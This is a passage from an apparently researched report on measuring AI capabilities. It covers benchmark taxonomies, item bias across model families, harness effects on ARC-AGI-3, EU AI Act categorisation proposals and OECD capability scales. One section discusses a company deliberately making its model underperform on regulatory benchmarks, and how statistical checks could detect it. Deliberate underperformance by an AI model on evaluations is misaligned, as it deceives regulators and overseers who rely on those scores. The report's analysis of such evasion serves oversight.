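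The scope note is mainly what separates the two terms. PlanBench's prompt describes what has gone wrong, so the model doesn't have to notice the problem. The Vortex Labs request gives no such hint, so an agent that is excellent at revising plans could still fail it because it never suspected that the empty result was wrong. The entry therefore lists adaptability as a related term, not a synonym.

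Replanning after a failure has both planning and error recovery as broader terms, because it is a kind of each. Thesauri allow this, and it avoids deciding whether Fudan's researchers or Huawei's classify replanning correctly. However, adding the scores for planning and error recovery together would count replanning tasks twice.

### One vocabulary, translation tables or common scales

If every benchmark maker used a thesaurus as a common vocabulary to label new tasks, results would be much simpler to read. But someone would have to maintain the vocabulary indefinitely and persuade competing teams to adopt it, and those teams would lose distinctions they drew for good reasons. Skill2Env, for example, separates changes with a fault from changes without one because its designers have to build the faults. DeepMind's researchers separate noticing an error from correcting it, which helps with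 diagnosis. The experts at NIST's workshop on agent tools could not agree on one classification even for the tools.

Translation tables record how the terms in one list correspond to those in others, without changing the lists. SKOS, a web standard for publishing vocabularies, already has labels for exact, close, broader, narrower and related matches. Ritchie's "adaptability" would be a close match for Fudan's "adaptive revision" and a related match for DeepMind's "planning".

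The five distinct lists in the first table need ten translation tables, one for each pair, and a sixth list would need five more. If every list were translated into one central thesaurus, each would need only one table. Translation tables also need updating whenever a team changes its definitions.

Translation tables also can't convert scores. If a model gets 60% on OmniaBench's planning tasks, you can't use a table to work out its score on planning as Ritchie defines it, because that score depends on which of the tasks required the model to revise its plan. The tables are useful for finding relevant tests and spotting false matches.

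To make scores comparable, evaluators need to label individual tasks on shared scales. If the same annotators rated every task in OmniaBench and Ritchie's shop this way, as ADeLe does for question-and-answer benchmarks, the names that the original teams chose would no longer matter. Rating OmniaBench's 1,431 tasks on 18 scales would take only 25,758 labels, less than a tenth of the number that GPT-4o produced for ADeLe. Most of the work would come earlier, because ADeLe has no scales for planning, replanning or tool use, and experts would have to write them. People would also have to check a sample of the labels. Every benchmark maker would have to release their tasks, which makes it easier for the tasks to end up in training data.

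Agent tasks are harder to label than written questions because what a task demands can depend on what the agent does. An agent that searches for the graphics card by its model number never sees the empty result, so it never needs to adapt, and it's unclear whether the task should count as a test of adaptability. Labelling the task doesn't resolve this, but its designer can, by making sure that every route runs into the problem. In one Skill2Env pattern, the confirmation of an action gets lost, so the agent has to check whether the action went through before trying again. If a task applies this pattern to the only payment tool, every agent that tries to pay will face the same demand, regardless of how the benchmark labels it.

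## Do the categories hold across model families and agent set-ups?

Even if every benchmark maker defined replanning the same way, a replanning score could mean different things for a Claude model and a Qwen model, or change when a developer puts different software around the same model. Psychologists have a similar problem when they give the same test across cultures or languages.

They want the test to have measurement invariance, which means that it measures the same thing, on the same scale, in every group. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI, explains how to check for this. The usual equation treats each answer on a questionnaire as

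answer = intercept + loading × trait + noise

The intercept is the typical answer of someone whose trait level is zero, and the loading is how strongly the answer rises with the trait. If one extra unit of extraversion raises people's agreement with "I enjoy parties" by 0.8 points but a language model's by only 0.1, the item is a poor measure of the model's extraversion. Researchers fit the equation to people's answers and to models' answers, then check whether the intercepts and loadings differ by more than chance would explain. Strong invariance requires both to match, while metric invariance, a weaker form, requires only the loadings to match. *Position* ran a short version of this check on a personality test and found that invariance between people and language models did not hold.

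### One item, two families

When answers are scored right or wrong, testers can check each item for differential item functioning, which means the item is harder for one group than for another of equal ability.

In this invented example, two model families, Alder and Birch, have 100 models each. Alder has 80 stronger models and 20 weaker ones, and Birch has 20 stronger and 80 weaker. The percentages below come from the Rasch model, with an ability of 2 for the stronger models and 0 for the weaker ones. Item 1 has a difficulty of 1 for both families, and item 2 has a difficulty of 1 for Alder but 0 for Birch.

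| Models | Item 1, Alder | Item 1, Birch | Item 2, Alder | Item 2, Birch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 27% | 27% | 27% | 50% |
| Stronger | 73% | 73% | 73% | 88% |
| All | 64% | 36% | 64% | 58% |

The families are 28 points apart on item 1, but only because Alder has more strong models. They are 6 points apart on item 2, but that item shows differential functioning because Birch models beat equally able Alder models on it. Perhaps its tool descriptions are in a format that Birch's developers used in training. If ten items in a 100-item test behaved like item 2, a weaker Birch model would score about 2.3 points more than an equally able Alder model.

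The check needs a reliable way to match models by ability, and ability is usually estimated from the rest of the test. If every item were one unit easier for Birch models, they would look one unit more able, and nobody could detect the problem from that test alone. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) faces a similar difficulty with translated benchmarks. Its groups are the same models answering in different languages, and the language itself changes how well they do, so it isn't clear what "equal ability" would mean. The study instead checks whether the items keep the same order across all the languages when ranked by properties such as difficulty.

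### Five families on five benchmarks

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for differential item functioning among Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi models. They used the recorded answers of 1,823 to 5,000 models on each of five benchmarks. For each item, they estimated how much better or worse each family did than its models' abilities would predict. They then kept the half of the items with the smallest family differences, preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty, and ranked the models again.

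Two precautions make the result more convincing. They chose the items using models from half of the uploaders and re-ranked the models from the other half, so no model influenced the choice of its own test. They also repeated the ranking with 1,000 random halves of each benchmark for comparison, because any shorter test will reorder some models.

The overall rankings barely changed, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families swapped places. Swaps were far more common among pairs that had started within one percentage point of each other:

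| Benchmark | What it tests | Pairs swapped, low-difference items | Pairs swapped, random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Harder academic knowledge | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | Common sense | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, a one-point lead over a model from another family is hardly better than a coin toss at predicting which model would lead on the low-difference items. Some of these swaps in order are unrelated to family, since near-tied models from the same family also swapped about 10 points more often than with random items. Between families, the effect was 7 to 18 points larger on the first four benchmarks. No family gained on every benchmark, so taking a point off every Qwen model, for example, wouldn't correct the problem.

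Nobody knows what causes these differences. They are not just noise, because both halves of the uploaders showed similar patterns on the same items. Zheng and Yang had two language models label the content of 250 high-difference items and 250 matched ones, but none of the labelled features reliably explained the pattern.

One possibility is that the analysis missed a sub-skill. If a science question also needs arithmetic, and one family is better at arithmetic, the question will look biased even though it tests both skills fairly. Zheng and Yang adjusted for many dimensions of ability to reduce this risk, but they say that some capability differences may remain. A different method of adjustment left the pattern intact but reduced the excess swaps from 17–29 points to 8–23. An item that gives odd results for one family may therefore be a sign that the evaluator's list of sub-skills is incomplete.

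The five benchmarks consist mostly of short written questions, so they don't show how far planning and tool-use scores depend on model family. But tool use has at least one obvious quirk specific to a model family. The small Qwen model did much better on simple function calls when researchers described the tools in ordinary instructions instead of its own format.

### When new models join the group

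The ability scale in item response theory has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted answers unchanged, so the software has to fix the scale by convention, usually by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?* (2026) notes that theory seldom justifies this choice and that the choice can affect the items' estimated properties and the test-takers' scores.

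The convention ties each model's score to the other models in the group. If five models have abilities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on some underlying scale, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the best model scores +1.41. If five newer models with abilities of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 then join, the mean rises to 5.5 and the standard deviation to 2.87. The model that scored +1.41 now scores −0.17, although none of its answers has changed.

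This kind of shift is fairly harmless, because the five old models keep their order and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The order can change when new models alter the items' estimated properties. In the two-parameter model, an item counts for more if it separates strong models from weak ones sharply. Suppose two old models each got 60 of 100 items right, one doing better on logic and the other on trivia. New, strong models then get every logic item right but still miss much of the trivia. The logic items now separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, so the old model that did better on logic moves ahead.

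In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues keep old scores comparable when they add benchmarks. They estimate the properties of an initial set of items, such as those in MMLU, from a group of reference models. When they add a benchmark, they keep those estimates fixed and estimate only the new items' properties. The scale still depends on which reference models they started with, and if the original items become too easy, they will no longer help to place new models.

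ADeLe's written rubrics avoid the reference group altogether, which Zhou and colleagues consider necessary because developers constantly replace both the systems and the benchmarks.

### What fixed scales leave open

A fixed scale gives an item the same level for every model, which is a problem when the item is easier for some models than for others. ADeLe's atypicality scale, for instance, rates how familiar an item is likely to be, but not which models saw it in training. If one developer's training data included a hard logic puzzle and its solution, that developer's models may solve it from memory and get a higher logic score. Burnell and colleagues recommend private test items and independent checks of both the tests and the results, which address this problem better than a rating can.

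Model families also often use different tokenisers, the programs that cut text into the fragments a language model receives instead of letters. One tokeniser might keep a product code whole while another cuts it into five pieces. Burnell and colleagues call the process "flawed and lossy" and cite models' trouble with spelling and their sensitivity to small changes in the text as evidence. Copying a product code would count as trivial under a rubric written for people, so a model that gets it wrong might appear bad at filling in a tool's arguments when the fault lies in how it takes in text.

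To check a fixed scale, researchers could take models from several families with the same estimated ability and see whether they succeed equally often on the same items. The ADeLe labels that best predicted success differed between families, which suggests they might not. The six Google and OpenAI systems that the Cambridge team profiled mostly had similarly shaped profiles. The categories may carry over between those two families, but the similarity could also come from using the same test items and labels for all six systems.

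### The same games in two harnesses

The software around a model can change its score more than the choice of model family does. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, agents play unfamiliar 2D games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark tests four abilities: exploring, modelling how the game works, working out the goal, and planning and carrying out the moves. These are combined into a single score based on how few actions an agent needs compared with people.

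OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the low score to ARC Prize's standard harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of the history once the total passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of cutting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

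ARC Prize now publishes results for two harnesses. It describes the standard one as a minimal interface, the same for every provider, in which a model carries forward whatever notes it writes. The other, the "provider adapter", uses the developer's own methods for preserving reasoning and summarising long conversations. The November results for the GPT-6.2 models come from an ARC Prize statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz.

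| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November) | 54.9% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads GPT-6.2 Sol by 15.4 points in the standard harness and by 1.8 with the adapter. The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on the harness. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six reasoning settings, and its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter.

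The games and the model were the same in both set-ups, so the standard harness must add a demand. In that harness, the model has to decide what it will need later and write it down, whereas the adapter preserves its earlier reasoning automatically. An evaluator who labelled only the games would miss this, because the demand level for an agent depends on both the item and the harness.

Comparisons between models mislead when the results aren't labelled with the harness used. ARC Prize's table of all its results lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column, but the first figure matches the standard harness and the second matches the adapter. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* made the same objection to OpenAI's launch publicity, which featured the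 99.9%.

### Adding tools to an unchanged model

Harnesses also change after an agent goes into use, as companies add tools and instructions. *EVOHARNESSBENCH* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures how this affects an agent whose model stays fixed. It arranges 802 existing tasks into stages. Each stage adds tools, packaged instructions ("skills") or specialist agents that the main agent can delegate to, and every task needs at least one of its stage's additions. The agent repeats its earlier tasks as the additions accumulate.

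Performance on the earlier tasks fell by 12.1% as tools accumulated, 13.8% as skills accumulated and 46.4% as specialist agents accumulated, although everything needed for those tasks was still available. These are relative drops from low starting points, so a fall from 10% to 5% would count as 50%. Still, a tool-use score could overstate how well the same model chooses tools after the company using it has added a hundred more.

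Giving an agent more tools can sometimes help. On 454 office tasks, a GPT-5 agent passed 26.0% when Ke and colleagues gave it only the tools listed in each task's label, and 30.2% when they gave it all the tools released so far. The extra tools probably allowed solutions that the labels had missed, though the agent used nearly three times as many tokens. An evaluator who removes tools that seem irrelevant to get a purer test may therefore make the task harder.

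The agents also differed greatly in how often they opened the skills. GPT-5 agents opened almost none of them. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, opened 82% when it ran GPT-5.5, and Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, opened 15%. Codex and Claude Code differ in both model and harness, so we can't tell which caused the gap. GPT-5 opened 31% after the researchers used an automatic method to improve the instructions in its prompts. A low score for using skills may therefore reflect a tendency that a few sentences in the prompt can change.

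### The whole system or the bare model

Given such large effects, evaluators have to decide whether they are testing the model alone or the whole system. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how their systems work inside and the parts may be impossible to separate. They also say that a model without its usual tools would behave differently from the product people use, and that the human brain has interconnected modules too.

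Burnell and colleagues see two drawbacks to testing a model together with its harness and tools. The model would seem to become more intelligent whenever the harness improved, which is like concluding that a person has become cleverer because they were given a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. Web search, for example, turns a test of historical knowledge into a test of searching. They offer no general rule and want evaluators to consider each test separately.

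One argument for profiling the bare model is that companies put the same model into many products. A developer choosing a model for a new product needs to know what it can do before anyone builds the harness, and a profile of someone else's finished system gives only a rough idea. Harnesses also change more often than models, so a system's profile goes out of date sooner. And if web search hides a model's weak memory, the weakness will reappear whenever the search tool fails.

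However, every test of a model needs some interface, and using the same one for every model may still favour some of them. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning from one step to the next, so a harness that deletes it tests them in conditions they were not trained for. The Decoder reports that the dispute over GPT-5.6 was partly about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features of Claude's. If so, the standard harness had the same effect as item 2 in the Alder and Birch example, but on every item.

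ARC Prize's practice of running both a standard and an adapted harness is the best approach available. The standard result allows comparison between providers, the adapted result is closer to what customers get, and the difference shows how much a model relies on its harness. Tests of single sub-skills also need a rule about which tools are allowed. For example, a search engine should be available in a test of tool use but switched off in a test of memory.

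### Comparing models with people

Burnell and colleagues want to measure each ability by the percentage of people a system outperforms, which would put different abilities on a common scale. The people sampled would represent adults with at least a high-school education or equivalent, and they would have the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how hard it is to test people and models under the same conditions. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took as its baseline the median number of actions among those who finished each level. GPT-6 Astra, with the adapter, used fewer actions than this on 96% of levels. But neither harness reproduces the conditions the human testers had. Models receive each frame of the game as text, while people play on a screen. The testers attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, or roughly ten minutes each, and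 had no scratch pad, whereas a model in the standard harness can keep written notes. People also remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, which the standard harness doesn't allow a model to do.

In another set-up, Astra could run code and wrote its own programs to solve mazes and track moving guards. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, not as a comparison with the human testers.

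People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48%, because the score depends on using few actions. By that estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol reached just over a quarter of the average tester's score on the public games in the standard harness and about four-fifths of it in OpenAI's harness.

Some categories apply to machines better than others. Zhou and colleagues consider "reasoning" and "comprehension" meaningful for AI, but find "working memory" and "processing speed" less useful. Burnell and colleagues avoid dividing memory into short-term and long-term because those terms describe brain mechanisms. They ask instead how well a system keeps track of information over time. Categories that describe a result seem safer than ones that describe how people achieve it. A few AI abilities, such as sensing distance by laser or producing an image directly, have no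 human counterpart from which to calculate a percentage.

Even a category that applies to both humans and models needs test items that work the same way for both. Zheng and Yang cite a 2026 method by Zeinfeld and colleagues for finding exam questions that function differently for humans and chatbots. A digit-memory test would probably contain many such questions. Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, while a language model can copy 50 from its prompt. The model would outperform everyone in the sample, but that would be little evidence that it could keep track of a reduced budget throughout a long booking job.

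## What do regulators and employers do with the results?

Regulators need a yes-or-no answer about an AI model, and employers need to know which work to give it. To get either answer from a capability profile, someone must first decide which sub-skills count, how to combine their scores and what score is high enough.

### When is a model "general-purpose"?

The EU AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The wording leaves open how much generality is significant and how many tasks make a wide range. A recital, a passage that helps people interpret the law, suggests that models with at least a billion parameters should count if they were trained on a large amount of data.

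The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked outside experts for a more precise method. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, proposed measuring what a model can do instead of how big it is. They started from the 14 abilities on Tolan's list and kept four: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. A regulator would then follow these steps:

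1. Exclude any model that can't take instructions for flexible tasks.
2. Test the model on items labelled with ADeLe demand levels, in a format it can handle, such as text or audio.
3. For each domain, find the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time.
4. Combine the domain scores into one measure of generality, either by averaging them or by counting how many reach a threshold.

Burden and colleagues also want to calibrate the levels against people, so that about one person in 1,000 could solve a level 3 item. Confirming a level 5 item directly would mean testing around 100,000 people, so they suggest testing people on easier items and extrapolating. Their illustration uses the uncalibrated scores of the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues had profiled.

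The table shows how many of the 15 would qualify at different thresholds for the average score.

| Threshold | Models that qualify | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 or 3.5 | 8 | Llama-3.1-405B (3.73) qualifies |
| 3.75 | 5 | Llama-3.1-405B fails; GPT-4o (3.90) qualifies |
| 4.0 | 4 | GPT-4o fails; a DeepSeek reasoning model with only 14 billion parameters (4.13) qualifies |
| 4.5 | 1 | Only OpenAI's o1 (5.33) is left |

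Burden and colleagues suggest that a threshold of about 4.0 matches people's intuitions about which models are general-purpose, and they give GPT-4o as an example. But GPT-4o averages 3.90 in their results, so it would fall below the threshold. The thresholds also conflict with the recital. Llama-3.2-3B has about three times the billion parameters the recital suggests, but its average of 2.35 is below every threshold in the table.

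The kind of average made little difference. The harmonic mean, which penalises low scores more than the ordinary average does, lowered models' scores by at most 0.14 and would not change any count in the table. Burden and colleagues conclude that the threshold matters much more than the formula. This is true of their data, but partly because they chose four domains in which these models are about equally strong.

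The ten omitted abilities include planning, memory, social interaction and metacognition, and tool use was not on the original list. A model that scores 4.2 in all four domains would pass a threshold of 4.0. If the regulator added planning and the model scored 2 on it, its ordinary average would fall to 3.76 and its harmonic mean to 3.44. The model would then fail on either measure, and the choice of average would matter more because the two would no longer be equal.

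Leaving out planning is reasonable if the law is meant to cover any broadly useful model, since a chatbot can help with many kinds of task without planning well. Burden and colleagues' claim that benchmark tests cover the ability to act towards a goal is less convincing, because a model could do well on ADeLe's single-answer questions but be unable to carry out a long job.

The method's main weakness is that its result depends on choices that the measurements can't justify. Burden and colleagues accept this. They say that other domains may be defensible, and they leave the final cut-off to the responsible authority without recommending one. They want the authority to review its threshold regularly and suggest that it publish the number with its reasons. They also offer a compromise in which a model qualifies if it reaches the threshold in three of the four domains.

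### Which models are among the most advanced?

The Act adds duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model can fall into this group by having high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the same collection of studies, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggested a capability test that uses no sub-skills. They ran 33 models on four benchmarks and used principal component analysis to combine each model's results into one score, which accounted for 69% of the variation between models. To calculate the score, a regulator would write each result as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiply it by its weight in the table, add the four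 products and subtract 5.25.

| Benchmark | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | Very hard science questions | 3.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 2.60 |
| MATH-level-5 | Competition mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Short coding problems | 1.98 |

A model has high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as high as a reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, as an example.

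Because the formula adds the scores, a strength can make up for a weakness. Qwen2.5-72B did worse than GPT-4o on academic knowledge and coding but passed with 1.11, mainly because of its mathematics score. Mistral Large narrowly failed with 0.94 and would have passed with two more percentage points on GPQA-diamond. After adjustment for how widely scores vary on each benchmark, the four weights are nearly equal, so a simple average would give much the same ranking.

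Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing in stages to save money. In their example, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. A model that passes goes on to GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and only the strongest take the remaining tests, which would include tests of coding agents on real software.

A company could avoid the extra duties by making its model look weak. It could train the model to fail the benchmarks, or test it with poor prompts and software. Hobbhahn and colleagues have several answers:

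- A low score would damage the company's reputation with customers.
- The regulator could forbid training on the test questions in either direction, and detect violations through statistical analysis or whistleblowers.
- Exact instructions for running each test would leave less room for a deliberately poor set-up.
- If the regulator gets a much better result with the methods the company claims to have used, the regulator's result counts.

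The last answer, statistical checks, is the strongest because it does not rely on the company's honesty. Reputation deters a company only if customers see the same score as the regulator. Statistical checks can work because benchmark scores usually rise and fall together, so one unusually low score stands out. Testing in stages weakens this check, since a company that deliberately keeps its model's score at 64% on MMLU-Pro never has to produce the other scores.

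A model can also look weak by accident. In the trial, DeepSeek-R1 came 31st out of 33, far below the older DeepSeek-V3 in fifth place, because it kept running out of tokens before giving an answer. A regulator who saw only the score could not have told this apart from deliberate underperformance. Hobbhahn and colleagues report the fault and call the trial a proof of concept, which a real scheme would have to improve on considerably.

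The proposal's larger weakness is that it would soon go out of date. OpenAI's o3-mini already scored 95% on MATH-level-5 and 97% on HumanEval, so those tests could soon stop distinguishing between the best models. Hobbhahn and colleagues want the regulator to update the benchmarks, thresholds and instructions every six months. They also say that by July 2025 o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference model than GPT-4o.

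The two studies' examples classify GPT-4o inconsistently. In one, it marks the boundary of the most advanced models, but in the other it doesn't qualify as general-purpose at a threshold of 4.0. A regulator who adopted both examples could find that a model has high-impact capabilities but isn't covered by the rules for general-purpose models.

Neither study is official policy, and the editors warn against treating the findings as the Commission's position. In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre said the experts' work had informed the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on which companies the rules cover. Those guidelines rely mainly on computing power rather than a capability profile. Under them, as a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. It is unclear whether the Commission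 has since used either of the proposed methods.

### The OECD's levels

Governments also want to know how AI compares with people, even when no legal decision depends on the answer. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (2025) describes how the organisation built its AI Capability Indicators for this purpose. Six of the nine scales cover mental and social abilities: language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, critical thinking (which includes metacognition) and memory (which includes knowledge and learning). The other three cover vision, handling objects and robotic intelligence. Planning comes under problem solving, and tool use has no scale.

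Each scale has five levels with written descriptions. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers everything people can do with that ability. On the language scale, for example, a level 1 system matches keywords, as in a simple web search. A level 3 system reliably understands and produces correct meanings and shows some logic and problem solving. A level 5 system can learn any language from a small amount of data and keeps learning.

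A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales over five years. They used benchmarks and competitions where these existed, and expert judgement for areas with few formal tests, such as creativity and social interaction. In late 2024, 25 researchers reviewed the framework, and the OECD revised it in response. The OECD set the ratings of AI systems in November 2024 and published them in June 2025 as a "beta" version.

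In the OECD ratings, the most advanced language models were at about level 3 for language. For social interaction, GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog Aibo were both at level 2. GPT-4o remembered past interactions well but had no body or sense of identity, while Aibo had a body and a basic identity but was worse at solving social problems. One level can therefore hide very different profiles, as a total score did for Agents A and B.

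The experts could not give language models a single level for problem solving. The models could accept problems described in everyday language, a level 3 ability, but the kinds of problem they could handle were closer to level 1. Conventional planning programs were at level 2 and outperformed people on well-defined jobs such as logistics.

Two OECD chapters also give different rules for placing a system on a level. One requires AI to show "all aspects" of the ability up to that level, although a particular system may lack some. The other requires only "most aspects" of the level's description. A system that meets four of a level's five requirements would qualify under the second rule but perhaps not under the first.

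The beta version appears to be the latest edition. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026, but in July 2026 it was still presenting the beta ratings on its page and promising a full version later. A separate OECD technical report covers the methods in more detail, responds to early feedback and adds a draft scale for consciousness.

The OECD has also started using the scales to analyse jobs. Its 2026 working paper, *The OECD AI exposure measure*, compares AI's levels on the nine scales with what each occupation requires, and combines the differences into an "AI Capability Gap". A small gap means AI is close to having the abilities the job needs. Office and administrative support jobs have the smallest gaps, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. The gaps are largest for jobs that need judgement in context, an understanding of other people,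 and responsibility. The OECD cautions that the real effects will also depend on regulation, how organisations change and whether they adopt AI.

The ratings' main weakness is their age. The problem-solving chapter describes language models as brittle, but Gemini 3.1 Pro has since solved more of a very hard set of Blocksworld problems than the best conventional planner. When the ratings go out of date, so do the job gaps based on them. The OECD responds that the descriptions of the levels will stay useful as the ratings change, because human abilities change slowly. It has planned regular updates, a monthly survey of experts and, from 2027, work on new tests for levels that have none.

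### Matching systems to jobs

Employers need a more specific measure than a rating for AI in general. Prunty and colleagues combined their profiles of six Google and OpenAI systems with a survey that asked workers which abilities their jobs need. They reasoned that workers know their own work well but can't reliably judge what an unfamiliar AI system can do.

The survey received 539 responses, 125 from partner companies and 414 from an online panel. Removing people who did not finish, rushed, or scored below 50% on a quiz left 410. The respondents worked in six areas, including warehousing, programming and hospitality.

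Each person chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, such as checking, researching and building rapport. After learning about the 18 capabilities in the original Cambridge list, they designed an imaginary "robot helper" for each activity. They chose the five capabilities it would need most and divided 100 points among them. The researchers averaged the points, counting unchosen capabilities as zero.

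Planning, language, general knowledge, working memory and memory for learned procedures had the most weight in nearly every activity. Activities differed mainly in the capabilities ranked next, with social abilities weighted more in work with people and pattern recognition more in analytical work. The six areas of work also had similar patterns of points, with an average correlation of 0.63.

The company employees and the online panel gave very similar answers, so the shared core does not come from one unusual group. It could still be partly a product of the method, since broad labels such as "planning" fit almost any activity.

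To score a system for an activity, Prunty and colleagues average its capability levels, weighted by the workers' points. Suppose an activity depends equally on planning and general knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with levels of 4.25 and 6.25, would score 5.25. Gemini 3 Flash would score about 4.25 and o4-mini about 3.99. If general knowledge had 80% of the weight, o4-mini would score higher than Flash, 5.40 to 5.37, because its knowledge level is higher.

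The real weights rarely changed the systems' ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, Gemini 3 Flash usually came second, and the other four systems overlapped. This follows from the common core, because if almost every activity needs planning and knowledge, and the systems differ mainly in planning and control, the same system will rank first for nearly all of them. An employer therefore learns little from the survey about which of these systems to choose.

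The method is more useful for choosing which work to try AI on first. Prunty and colleagues multiplied each activity's suitability for AI by how important workers said it was. Researching, administration and analysing data scored highest. The researchers also applied the method to one company, using answers from 35 employees. Communicating and researching looked like the best opportunities there. Problem solving and computer use were also important, but the AI systems were less suited to them.

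In the company analysis, an activity counts as suitable if its score is above the median for the activities on the list, so about half will always look suitable, even if no system can do any of them well. Prunty and colleagues point out that these categories are relative and that a company could set its own fixed thresholds instead.

The scores cannot predict success, because workers rated how important each capability is to their work, not how much of it the work requires. Someone who schedules three meetings a week and someone who schedules a factory's production might both give planning 40 points. A system's planning ability would then add the same amount to its score for both jobs, although it might be able to schedule the meetings but not the production. Prunty and colleagues compare their scores to an aptitude test, which helps an employer shortlist candidates but does not replace a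 probation period. They recommend small trials of the most promising uses.

They also propose using rubrics to rate the demands of real work, as they did for test items. This would put jobs and systems on the same scale and rely less on people noticing their own mental processes. Workers seldom chose spatial reasoning or object permanence, perhaps because people use these abilities without thinking about them.

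Even then, the ratings would describe what a job demands of a person. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely heavily on planning and learned procedures but an AI system may succeed by matching statistical patterns. They say their framework alone cannot resolve this problem, and that researchers will have to compare its scores with how AI systems perform once companies start using them.
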